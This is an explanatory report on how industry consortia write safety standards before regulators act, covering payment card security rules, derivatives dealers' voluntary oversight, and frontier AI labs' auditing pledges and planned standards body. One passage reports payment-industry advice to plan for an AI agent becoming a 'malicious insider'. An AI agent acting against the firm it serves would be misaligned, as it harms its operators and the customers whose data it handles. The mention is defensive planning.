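# How Industry Consortia Shape AI Safety Rules Before Regulators Act

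## How industry-written rules acquire legal force

An industry consortium is a group of firms, often competitors, that writes common rules or tools for its members or its whole industry. When a new risk appears, a consortium often publishes a standard before any regulator does, and regulators then have to decide whether to adopt it, adapt it or write something else. This has happened in finance with stolen card numbers, derivatives and automated trading, and it is now happening with artificial intelligence.

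In February 2026 the US Treasury published the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a set of safeguards for financial firms that use AI. According to the announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, a committee of regulators and an industry coordinating council worked on it together. The law firm Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes their partnership as calling the framework "industry-led". More than 100 financial institutions took part. The framework has 230 control objectives, which state what a safeguard must achieve but leave the method to the firm. No bank has to follow it, but the law firm ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that it will become a reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations even where no regulator formally adopts it.

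The companies that build the most capable AI models have less detailed commitments and a shorter timetable. On 3 December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also promised to have "minimum internal standards" for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The published commitments don't assign any outside body to set that minimum. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledges could still become binding, and the companies would then have drafted a good part of the law that governs them. When they signed the underlying accord in September,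 the White House was weighing whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Industry-written rules can make careless firms raise their safety standards years before a regulator would have acted, but they can also leave the public with weaker protection than a regulator would have chosen.

### Why firms write first and regulators borrow

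Firms' most obvious motive for sharing a standard is to cut costs. A bank with two hundred software suppliers and a supplier with two hundred bank customers both save work if everyone fills in the same questionnaire. The Treasury said that "inconsistent terminology and uneven risk management practices" made AI hard to govern and oversee in finance. Firms also learn from pooling what they know, since each has seen only its own failures. And a shared standard reassures customers who cannot inspect the safeguards themselves.

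Firms also write standards to forestall regulation, though they are less eager to advertise this motive. A working standard gives a regulator a reason to wait, and the firms that drafted it know they can meet it, though their smaller rivals may not be able to. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who drafts them, which companies can take part, and "whose interests the rules are protecting." Cohere competes with the firms he criticized, so he has an interest too, but his questions are fair ones to ask of any consortium.

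Regulators borrow industry rules because writing and maintaining technical rules is slow and few of their staff can do it. American bank regulators tried doing it themselves in cybersecurity. In June 2015 their joint council, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), released a voluntary Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) for banks, which it withdrew ten years later. The FFIEC's *CAT Sunset Statement* describes the tool's fundamental controls as sound, but the council chose not to update it and referred banks to newer government and industry resources.

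In AI the shortage is worse, because testing a leading model takes scarce researchers and a great deal of computing power. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test models before release and argued that, for this reason, industry should provide most of its funding. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has three years of testing experience but still plans to develop good practice with the companies. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says this practice could later inform formal standards, and that the institute does not want to "mandate requirements".

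### The routes to legal force

A private standard is a written requirement issued by a non-governmental body. It is not binding on its own, but it can become binding in several ways, and more than one may apply to the same standard.

Contracts can make industry-written rules binding without government action. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require banks, and through them shops, to meet the card industry's security standard as a condition of taking cards. A shop that ignores the standard breaches its contract but breaks no law, though the difference is small for a business that depends on card payments.

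Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of what it expects. It is not law, but examiners use it, and a bank that departs from it may have to explain why. When the FFIEC withdrew its Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, it listed the Profile, a cybersecurity framework from an industry body called the Cyber Risk Institute, among the possible replacements. The council added that it endorsed no particular tool and that examiners might look at matters the tools don't cover. FFIEC's event page, *Cybersecurity Assessment Tool (CAT) Transition* (2025), shows that the council also hosted a webinar on the Profile eighteen days before the old tool was removed. A compliance officer could probably infer that the council approved of the Profile, even without an explicit endorsement.

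A safe harbour protects a firm from liability in court if the firm meets a named standard. Under Chapter 1354 of the Ohio Revised Code, a company sued over a data breach has an affirmative defence, which can defeat the claim, if it has kept and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to an industry-recognised framework. Section 1354.03 lists the accepted frameworks, beginning with publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. Because the section refers to the "current version" of each framework, whoever revises one changes what a defendant in Ohio has to prove, without a new vote in the legislature.

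Through incorporation by reference, a law or regulation makes an outside document binding by naming it. American states do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes, and Nevada did it with the payment card security standard. A federal regulation incorporates one approved edition, so an older edition can remain binding after the private body updates its document, until the agency acts again. The private body may also hold the copyright in this part of the law and charge for copies.

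A self-regulatory organisation is a standing, industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. In supervised self-regulation, the strong form, a government agency oversees that body. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American stockbrokers in this way. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the three companies plan a standards body modelled on FINRA but without government oversight. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order that would have provided it failed to win enough support inside the administration.

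The opposite outcome is override, in which a regulator or legislature replaces the industry's standard with a different binding rule. Australia may do this. On 10 November 2026, its government announced plans to impose six safety and security duties on frontier AI companies (developers of the most advanced models). A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. The government has set no date for the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

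### The American preference for private standards

In the United States, an agency that adopts industry standards is following federal policy. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 wrote into law a preference already in a White House circular. The 2016 revision of that circular, the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), requires federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of government-written ones, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own anyway must report its reasons. Agencies still work under this policy. The Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026), for example, offers templates for the annual submissions.

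A text earns the name of voluntary consensus standard through the way its authors wrote it. The circular has five tests for the body responsible:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on equal terms, and can see how the process works.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows time to review drafts and resolves conflicting views impartially.
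- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

A consortium of banks or AI developers writing rules for itself would have trouble meeting the balance requirement, but an agency may still use its standard if that standard is suitable and no suitable consensus standard exists. Commenters on the 2016 revision wanted this flexibility particularly for emerging technologies. The procedural tests may therefore have the least effect on new risks, where consortia tend to write rules first.

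Agencies still have considerable discretion. They can treat a standard as "impractical" if it would be inadequate, ineffectual or simply less useful than another. They should consider factors such as the level of protection the standard provides and any barriers, such as fees, that keep small firms and public interest groups out of the drafting. They may also add to a private standard where their duties require more. The circular favours performance standards, such as control objectives, which state the result and leave the method open. It allows agencies to scrutinise standards on terminology or methods of measurement less closely than standards involving less objective judgements. By that test, the glossary of AI terms that the Treasury released alongside its framework should need less scrutiny than a decision about how much risk a bank may accept from an AI system.

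### Floors, averages and the rule that never came

Suppose an examiner scores five firms' controls, meaning the safeguards each firm has in place and can demonstrate, from 0 to 100. The firms score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90. The average is 58, and the safety floor, the lowest level of protection any firm provides, is 20. The firms then agree on an industry standard of 50.

| Situation | Scores of the five firms | Floor | Average |
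|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 20, 40, 60, 80, 90 | 20 | 58 |
| Industry standard of 50 | 50, 50, 60, 80, 90 | 50 | 66 |
| Industry standard of 50, stronger firms relax | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Regulator's rule of 70 | 70, 70, 70, 80, 90 | 70 | 76 |
| Regulator's rule of 40 | 40, 40, 60, 80, 90 | 40 | 62 |

The standard looks like a clear success if the two weakest firms improve and the others stay as they are, but the stronger firms might cut back. Once every firm holds the same certificate, customers may be unable to tell a firm scoring 90 from one scoring 50, and a safe harbour set at 50 protects both equally in court. If all three stronger firms cut back to the standard, the lowest score still rises from 20 to 50, but the average falls from 58 to 50. The lowest score matters more where one firm's failure can spread to the rest, while the average, ideally weighted by number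 of customers, matters more where the harm stays with each firm's own customers.

Comparing an industry standard with no standard is also an easy test for it to pass. A fairer test compares it with the rule that would probably have applied without it. If a regulator would have required 70, the industry's 50 left the floor 20 points lower and the average 10 points lower, even if no firm relaxed its practices. If the regulator would have required 40, or nothing at all, the same 50 was a gain. People who agree on every fact about a standard can still disagree about whether it helped, because they can differ on what rule would have applied otherwise.

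Timing complicates this further. Suppose the regulator would need four years to produce its rule of 70, while the industry standard of 50 takes effect at once. Without the standard, the floor is 20 for four years and 70 for the next six, an average of 50 over the decade. If the standard arrives and the regulator still acts on schedule, the average rises to 62, so the early standard only helps. But the regulator may never act, because firms have bought systems to meet the standard, auditors have trained on it, and examiners have built their checklists around it. This is called lock-in, when a weak standard persists because others have built on it. The floor then stays at 50, which matches the ten-year average without the standard but leaves the public 20 points worse off in every year after that.

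Real controls have no numerical scores, and no one can directly observe the rule a regulator would have written if industry had not acted first. Indirect evidence comes from drafts that regulators shelved, rules that other countries adopted for the same risk, and any rules the regulator eventually wrote.

### Four questions and the regulators concerned

This comparison covers nine cases, five from finance and four from AI. For each, the questions are who wrote the standard, how it gained force, what the regulator kept or changed, and what the outcomes were. "Outcomes" here means losses, failures or refunds where anyone counted them, and otherwise the safeguards that firms put in place. The last question is the hardest to answer for AI because most of the texts are too new to have a record.

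The finance cases involve several American agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the stock and bond markets and supervises FINRA. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and many other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Three agencies share most bank supervision: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks. They sit on the FFIEC with the consumer finance bureau, the credit union regulator and representatives of the states. Congress created that council to make supervision uniform, so nearly every bank in the country learns of a standard the council mentions.

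In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority regulates how financial firms treat their customers, and Parliament created a separate Payment Systems Regulator for the networks that carry money between accounts. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is both central bank and financial regulator. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, but its recommendations have no legal force until a national authority acts on them.

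## The payment card security standard that became state law

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for every business that stores, processes or transmits payment card details. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB originally ran their own security programmes, and retailers complained that work to satisfy one network did not count with the others. The networks merged their requirements into PCI DSS in 2004. In September 2006 they set up a company, the PCI Security Standards Council, to maintain it. The timeline in the Council's *Celebrating 20 Years* dates the standard's first release to 2006, but Verizon Business (2023), part of a telecoms company that sells PCI assessments, dates it to 2004.

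The standard has 12 main requirements, divided into more than 220 smaller ones. The most important bars merchants from keeping the data on a card's magnetic stripe after a sale, because a thief can use it to make counterfeit cards. Merchants must also make stored card numbers unreadable, install software patches, log access to their systems and test their defences.

The five founders share ownership and governance of the council equally, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Founding Members*. Merchants, banks and technology companies can join and comment on drafts. More than 500 organisations had joined by March 2009, when a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on whether the standard reduced cybercrime. Bob Russo, who ran the council, told the subcommittee that the council was one of hundreds of private bodies developing voluntary consensus standards,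 and cited the 1995 Act and the White House circular that tell federal agencies to use them. Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft chain Michaels, disagreed, saying the card companies and banks kept all the power over the rules and the fines.

Jones had the stronger argument, at least on the circular's test of balance, because all five owners are card networks. The networks still own the council, but it has since given other members more say. Its board of advisers now has 64 member organisations, which can vote on new standards and major revisions before release, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

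### Enforcement by contract

The council publishes the standard but cannot inspect or fine shops. The networks and banks do that through their contracts. The bank that processes a shop's card sales tracks whether the shop complies.

Large merchants need a yearly assessment by an outside assessor whom the council has trained and approved, while smaller ones can certify themselves, according to the hearing's chair (Clarke, 2009, *Prepared Statement*). Approved vendors also scan merchants' networks for weaknesses every quarter. Merchants that fail to comply can face fines or lose the right to take cards. Visa also set aside $20 million to reward large merchants that complied. By 2009, about 90% of large American merchants had shown that they met the standard.

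Merchants complained that the networks had written rules that other people had to pay for. According to Clarke, the largest merchants spent as much as $18 million a year on compliance. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation, a trade association, called PCI DSS "a tool to shift risk off the banks' and credit card companies' balance sheets".

His best example was data storage. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank asks the shop for a record of the sale, and the shop loses the money if it can't find one. Shops therefore kept card numbers, which were what thieves wanted. In 2007 the federation had proposed that shops keep only an authorisation code and a receipt without the full card number. Hogan said the card industry dismissed the idea without addressing its merits. Visa's witness, Joseph Majka, replied that Visa did not require merchants to keep card numbers. But Jones pointed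 out that shops deal with their own banks rather than with Visa, and that the requests they received identified each sale by its card number.

Russo replied that the council did not write its rules "in a vacuum". The federation itself was a member, and each revision went through two rounds of feedback. He also noted that his critics disagreed, since Hogan said the rules changed constantly while Clarke thought an update every two years was too slow. These were reasonable answers about the drafting process, but they did little to address the storage complaint, because the networks and banks set the rules on disputed charges and the council could not change them.

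### Three states borrow from the standard

Minnesota legislated first, in 2007. The Minnesota Legislature's *Access Devices; Breach of Security* turns the central rule of PCI DSS into law without mentioning the standard. A business may not keep a card's security code, its PIN verification number or the full contents of its magnetic stripe once the bank has approved the sale. For debit purchases with a PIN, it may keep them for up to 48 hours after approval. If a business breaks this rule and then suffers a breach, it must reimburse the banks that issued the affected cards for costs that can include replacing cards, closing accounts, refunding fraudulent purchases and notifying customers.

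Nevada adopted the whole standard in 2009, unlike Minnesota, which had adopted only part of one subsection, as the law firm InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009) noted. Since January 2010, the Nevada Legislature's *Security and Privacy of Personal Information* has required any business in the state that accepts cards to "comply with the current version" of PCI DSS. A business that complies owes no damages for a breach unless its own gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused it. Since 2021, a violation has also counted as a deceptive trade practice.

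Washington's law, which took effect in July 2010, uses PCI DSS mainly as a defence. The Washington State Legislature's *Liability of processors, businesses, and vendors* requires a business whose carelessness causes a breach to reimburse banks for reissuing cards to Washington residents. The business is exempt if the card data was encrypted or if the business had passed a PCI DSS assessment within the previous year. An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *2SHB 1149* (2009), required both encryption and certification. The final law also makes the assessment "nonrevocable" for this purpose, so a merchant keeps its defence even if someone decides after the breach that it should not have passed.

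| | Minnesota (2007) | Nevada (2009) | Washington (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law borrows | The ban on storing certain data | The whole standard | The certificate |
| Merchants covered | All that accept cards | All that accept cards | Those with more than six million card transactions a year |
| Effect after a breach | Merchants that broke the ban repay card issuers | Compliant merchants owe no damages, with exceptions for serious misconduct | Certified merchants owe card issuers nothing under the statute |
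| Effect of a new version | None | Merchants' duties change | The test for certification changes |

If a large retailer passes its assessment in January, stops checking its security logs in March and loses a million card numbers to hackers in June, its liability to the banks depends on the state. In Washington, the January certificate still protects it from the banks' claims under the statute. In Nevada, it has lost its protection because it no longer complied with the standard at the time of the breach. In Minnesota, it owes the banks money only if it kept forbidden data, whether or not it checked its logs. Minnesota's law is the narrowest of the three, but it gives merchants the clearest incentive. They can avoid liability by deleting the data, and certification does not excuse keeping it.

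Minnesota and Washington gave these claims to banks rather than cardholders, who were already protected from most fraud losses. The two states were mainly settling a dispute between industries over who should pay. Washington's law now also appears in contracts, such as the University of Washington's *PCI Compliance Rider* (2025), which binds suppliers to both the state statute and PCI DSS.

### Naming the current version

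As with Ohio's safe harbour, the requirements of Nevada's law change whenever the standard does, and here card networks own the company that revises it. *Nevada's Security of Personal Information Law Post Four* (2009), from the law firm InfoLawGroup, called the constant revisions one of the biggest problems with the new law. *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard Comes to Nevada* (2009), from another law firm, Fox Rothschild, pointed out that the law relies on compliance deadlines in the standard or from the council, but the card companies were setting the deadlines.

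Nevada legislators did not have to approve any of the 64 new requirements in version 4.0, which the council published in March 2022. Verizon Business described the requirements as part of the largest update since 2004. According to Verizon, version 4.0 took effect on 1 April 2024, and organisations had until 31 March 2025 to comply fully. Nevada seems comfortable relying on standards that others update. It now also tells its own agencies to follow, as far as practicable, either the current version of the CIS Controls, a private security checklist, or the corresponding NIST standards.

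A technical rule copied into a statute can also become outdated if the legislature does not update it. American card companies began moving from magnetic stripes to chips in October 2015, but Minnesota has not amended its 2007 statute. The statute defines "microprocessor chip data", but its ban covers the full contents of the stripe and not those of the chip.

The PCI Security Standards Council has issued guidance on AI but has not made that guidance part of PCI DSS. In March 2025 it published *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), guidelines for assessors who use AI to review documents or draft reports. The guidelines treat AI as a tool and leave a human assessor responsible for the result. Later that year the council published *AI Principles*, which covers AI inside payment systems. Its only "must" is that AI systems meet whatever PCI requirements already apply.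 The rest is advice, such as keeping cryptographic keys away from AI systems and planning for the possibility that an AI agent becomes a "malicious insider". Firms may let an AI isolate part of a network during an attack without human approval. Malone (2026), in *The AI Exchange*, has since interviewed payment firms about AI for the council's blog.

Because this advice isn't part of the standard, Nevada's law doesn't make it binding. If the council added it to the next version, Nevada merchants would have to follow it by law. This may matter to legislators elsewhere, since articles such as PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) now offer payment standards as a model for the body that leading AI developers are planning.

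### Certified companies and stolen cards

Many firms that pass the annual assessment don't stay compliant for the rest of the year. Verizon's reports track how many organisations still meet every requirement when assessors make an interim check. In 2015 the trade magazine Digital Transactions reported that 80% had failed this check. The share in full compliance then peaked at 55.4% in 2016 and fell to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. These figures cover organisations that were assessed, not a random sample of shops, and missing a single control is enough to fail. Even so, the compliance rates are far below Visa's 90%. Responding to an earlier fall, the PCI Security Standards Council noted in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) that it does not enforce compliance.

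Hackers have also stolen card data from companies certified as compliant. On 27 February 2008 the grocery chain Hannaford learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. The company received its PCI certification the next day, while the intrusion was still in progress, according to documents that Clarke's committee obtained. Visa removed the payment processor Heartland from its list of compliant companies after hackers broke in.

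Visa and the council said that no fully compliant company had ever been breached. Majka said Visa's reviews had found gaps in every case, and that those gaps were major contributors to the breaches. Russo compared the breached firms to a homeowner who passes a fire inspection and then lets the smoke detector batteries run down. Representative Ben Ray Luján replied that if a fire suppression system proved inadequate, the regulator responsible for monitoring it had not done its job. He said that with PCI DSS, "there is no one overseeing this".

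The claim that no compliant company has suffered a breach is weaker evidence than it sounds. If nearly three-quarters of firms fail an interim check, as they did in 2019, investigators will probably find a gap at any firm they examine, breached or not. The gap may have let the thieves in, or it may just be a common lapse. To tell which, investigators would have to inspect firms that weren't breached just as closely. Majka's statement that the thieves used simple entry methods, which the standard addressed, is more persuasive, but Visa was judging its own programme.

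Heartland's breach also exposed a gap in the standard. PCI DSS required companies to encrypt card data sent over the public internet but not over private networks, and the thieves captured data in transit on a private network. Jones said Michaels had been asking for three years to send its bank encrypted transactions but still had to decrypt card numbers before sending them. Russo answered that encryption was expensive, that some merchants could not afford it immediately, and that firms following the rest of the standard did not need it on internal networks. He said the council had commissioned an independent study of the technology. The cost to merchants was a fair concern, but banks would also have had to pay, and Michaels, a large merchant, was asking for more security than its bank would accept.

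The same dispute returned after hackers breached Target's systems in late 2013, because Target had also passed its assessment. eWEEK reported that the breach put the personal information of 70 million Americans at risk. According to PYMNTS's *More Lawmakers Hear From Industry On Payments Security*, the council's chief technology officer told lawmakers that its standards remained "the best line of defense". The breach also drew attention to the law in Minnesota, Target's home state. *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026) says card companies are likely to use that law to recover the cost of replacing customers' cards after large breaches.

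In 2009, Clarke asked the witnesses for hard evidence that the standard reduced breaches or fraud. Russo said the council kept no statistics on breaches. Majka said nobody knew how many breaches the standard had prevented, but that merchants had deleted so much old data that thieves no longer found several years' worth on a single server. That benefit is plausible, and it comes from the same rule that Minnesota copied.

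The standard's effect is hard to isolate because the networks imposed it on nearly everyone who takes cards, leaving few similar firms outside it for comparison. The state laws offer a better opportunity, since a researcher could compare the card data that small merchants on either side of Minnesota's border kept on their servers before and after 2007. National chains would be less useful because a chain may run one system for all its stores.

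There were also signs that stronger firms had lowered their security goals. Clarke said that for millions of businesses the standard was "the ceiling and not the floor". According to Hogan, many merchants had to scrap good security programmes for ones that met the rules but were not necessarily better. Neither measured this effect, and Hogan was arguing on behalf of his members. If they were right, the standard may have raised the minimum level of protection more than the average.

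### The four answers

The card networks wrote the standard after consulting the merchants who would pay much of its cost. Contracts made it binding before any state acted, and they would still bind nearly every American shop to it if all three state laws were repealed. The states left the security rules largely unchanged and mainly altered liability. Minnesota and Washington gave banks a claim against merchants, while Nevada and Washington gave compliant or certified merchants a defence.

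PCI DSS probably raised the minimum level of card security, mostly because the likely alternative was no general federal rule. CU Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009) reported that lawmakers had suggested Congress might step in if the industry could not police itself. In December 2015 a House committee advanced a data security bill, which the Electronic Payments Coalition's *EPC Statement on The Data Security Act of 2015 (H.R. 2205) Markup* (2015) welcomed as a way to hold retailers to standards the payments industry had already adopted. The bill never became law. Jones, who had little reason to flatter the networks, accepted that card data was safer than before PCI DSS, though he thought it would probably have become safer anyway.

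The standard looks less impressive beside the technical changes the industry could have made sooner. Britain began moving to chip cards years before the United States, and losses on card transactions there fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to British payments association figures cited by Clarke. Some of the fraud moved to countries where criminals could still use counterfeit magnetic stripes. It's hard to say whether PCI DSS delayed chips in America, but it let the networks respond to fraud without replacing the old cards, while shops paid much of the cost.

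## Derivatives dealers' voluntary standards before the 2008 crisis

Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. The most common kind is the interest rate swap, in which one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that moves with the market.

A few large banks and securities firms dominated derivatives dealing, and in 1993 they began writing standards for it. They lacked the card networks' power to fine merchants or cut them off. Regulators could push banks to follow the standards but had little authority over the other dealers. Congress considered extending that authority in 1994, passed a law in 2000 that kept most of the market outside it, and reversed that policy in 2010, after the financial crisis.

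### The Group of Thirty goes first

The Group of Thirty is a policy organisation whose members come from central banks, private banks, securities firms and universities. It published *Derivatives: Practices and Principles* in July 1993, when Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, ran the group. Dennis Weatherstone of J.P. Morgan, one of the biggest derivatives dealers, co-chaired the committee behind the report.

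The committee told dealers to value their portfolios at market prices every day, use computer models to test how risky their holdings were, and make sure chief executives understood why their firms used derivatives. It recommended measuring market risk with a statistic called value at risk, which regulators later built into their capital rules.

Only four of the 24 recommendations were for public officials. One was to recognise netting, which lets two firms settle all their contracts as a single sum if either fails. Suppose a dealer owes a failed bank $90 million on one swap, and the bank owes the dealer $100 million on another. Without netting, the dealer may have to pay the $90 million in full and then claim its $100 million alongside other creditors. With netting, it has only $10 million at stake.

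The committee saw little need for new rules. "Supervisory concerns can be addressed within present regulatory structures and approaches," it concluded, according to American Banker's *Rise in Derivatives Poses No Fundamental Risks to Market, Study Says*. Volcker wrote in the foreword that the authors, as private participants in the market, had "deliberately intruded little on the domain of the regulators." They therefore avoided contentious questions such as minimum capital, which regulators were then debating. International securities regulators were more cautious. Their guidance, which appears in the British Columbia Securities Commission's *BIS Derivatives Papers*, warned that adequate risk controls "cannot be left solely to the influence of market forces."

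Firms took up the advice quickly. By December 1994, 54% of institutions were stress testing their derivatives portfolios and another 39% planned to start within a year, according to American Banker's *Landmark Derivatives Guide By Group of 30 Credited for Keeping Industry*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve also issued guidance consistent with the recommendations, so bank examiners soon backed the industry's advice.

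### Congress's auditors ask for a law

Other dealers had no such examiners. A May 1994 study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that 15 firms did most of the American dealing (GAO 1994). Federal examiners inspected the banks among them and required them to hold capital. Securities firms dealt through affiliates, which sent the SEC quarterly figures but faced no inspections or capital requirement. Insurers' affiliates had no federal oversight, although the insurers' derivatives business had doubled between 1990 and 1992.

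GAO accepted that the Group of Thirty's recommendations had improved risk management, but objected that nobody could make every major dealer follow them and that new entrants might take bigger risks to win business. If a large dealer failed, trading in several markets could freeze at once and taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue. The agency therefore urged Congress to put the securities and insurance affiliates under a federal regulator, with capital standards and annual examinations. A House bill, H.R. 4503, would have required regulators to set consistent standards for capital, disclosure and examinations, according to GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994).

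On 7 April 1994, six weeks before the study came out, the Securities Industry Association (1994) wrote to the SEC on behalf of eight dealers. It offered regular reports on the firms' risks and proposed capital adequacy standards based on the dealers' own models. It argued that a voluntary structure "would be more efficient and productive than developing other supervisory structures." It also assured the SEC that dealers had operated without a serious incident from mismanaged market or credit risk.

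### Six firms promise to report

Six of the eight firms (CS First Boston, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers) formed the Derivatives Policy Group at the SEC's initiative. In March 1995 they announced their Framework for Voluntary Oversight. Its four parts covered internal controls, reports on credit exposures, estimates of possible losses relative to capital, and dealings with less expert customers.

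GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996) gives the fullest account of how the voluntary standards worked. Every quarter, five of the firms reported their 20 largest exposures, their revenues and the credit quality of their portfolios to the SEC and the CFTC. The agencies had not been receiving this information before, and they used it in their risk assessments. CS First Boston didn't report because the Bank of England already supervised its derivatives affiliate. The five reporting firms accounted for over 90% of derivatives business among American securities firms.

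Most of the framework's weaknesses concerned what would happen when something went wrong. The firms' reports named trading partners only if the agencies asked, and a CFTC official doubted that anyone could reach the firms fast enough in a crisis. Outside auditors reviewed the firms' risk models but gave no opinion on them, because there were no accepted criteria for judging them. The framework had no penalty for a firm that stopped reporting. Officials told GAO that they relied on their oversight of the parent firms and on the firms' fear for their reputations.

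Recent losses showed why written controls mattered and why they might not be enough. Orange County, California, had filed for bankruptcy in December 1994 after losing about $1.7 billion, and the British bank Barings collapsed two months later. Gerald Corrigan of Goldman Sachs, who chaired the six-firm group, said both failures would have been much less likely if those in charge had adopted similar early-warning systems. At Barings, however, one employee both made trades and recorded them, and GAO noted that the bank's internal auditors had reported this weakness. Management did nothing about it, and a voluntary framework could not have made them act.

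### How the framework helped to hold off legislation

The Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995) reported that the firms announced their framework "hoping to head off a congressional crackdown." At the launch, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt, whose staff had helped draft the framework, said he had resisted seeking a "legislative fix" because he would not have known precisely what to ask for. His explanation was odd, since Congress's auditors had supplied a list of proposals ten months earlier.

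The best evidence that the argument worked comes from Representative Jim Leach, who introduced H.R. 20, a bill to improve oversight of derivatives, in 1995. Congress never passed it, but by July 1998 he no longer seemed to mind. He told a hearing of his committee that industry and regulators "have, on their own, implemented its major provisions" (House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, *H.R. 4062 — The Financial Derivatives Supervisory Improvement Act of 1998*, 1998). He singled out the Derivatives Policy Group for taking the lead on what were, in effect, "policing standards". Robert Mackay, an economist who had argued against new legislation in the Cato Institute's *Regulating Derivatives*, told American Banker that the industry's quick improvements had helped relieve policymakers' concerns.

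The Republican takeover of Congress in January 1995 also made new financial regulation less likely, whatever the dealers did. By 1998 the dealers were relying mainly on a different argument.

In May of that year the CFTC, under Brooksley Born, published a paper asking whether its rules for over-the-counter derivatives needed to change. The law required futures contracts to trade on an exchange, so a swap might be void if a court decided it was really a future. Dealers told Leach's committee that just raising the question put trillions of dollars of contracts in doubt. Chase Manhattan's witness said the bank would probably move the business to London if the uncertainty remained. The Treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the SEC expressed "grave concerns" about the paper. Their agencies also drafted legislation to stop the CFTC from making rules while they studied the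 issue, according to a White House email quoted in POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*.

A few members of Congress thought this was an overreaction to a list of questions. Representative Bruce Vento said cooperation between agencies "shouldn't mean that you are co-opted". Two months after the hearing, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Its trading partners, including several of the big derivatives dealers, had let it build up enormous positions with very little capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought them together to arrange a $3.6 billion rescue.

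The study that followed nevertheless recommended less regulation of swaps. In the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, by then under a new chairman, found "no compelling evidence" of problems that would justify regulating swaps under futures law. They relied mainly on dealers to limit the risks of the firms they traded with. But they repeated an earlier recommendation for more information about securities firms' derivatives affiliates, calling the lack of access a gap in oversight, which four years of voluntary reports had evidently not closed.

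The President's Working Group on Financial Markets proposed no legislation for dealers tied to insurers, citing their small share of the market and the "apparent effectiveness" of private discipline. Congress enacted much of the group's advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. The act excluded most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the futures law and largely limited the SEC's role in swaps based on securities to policing fraud. It also exempted most energy trading, although the group had advised against extending the exclusion it proposed to commodities with finite supplies.

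The voluntary framework therefore probably did more to prevent legislation between 1994 and 1998 than to bring about the act of 2000, which resulted more from dealers' fears that their contracts might be invalid.

### Value at risk becomes a capital rule

While Congress was deciding not to regulate derivatives dealers, bank regulators were adopting value at risk, the dealers' preferred measure of risk. A bank's one-day 99% value at risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. More exactly, if L is the loss over a chosen period, the 99% value at risk is the smallest amount v for which the probability that L exceeds v is at most 1%.

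Banks often estimate one-day value at risk by calculating what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, then taking roughly the fifth-worst loss. The figure is easy to explain to a chief executive and lets a bank compare a currency desk with a bond desk, but it doesn't measure how large the four worse losses were.

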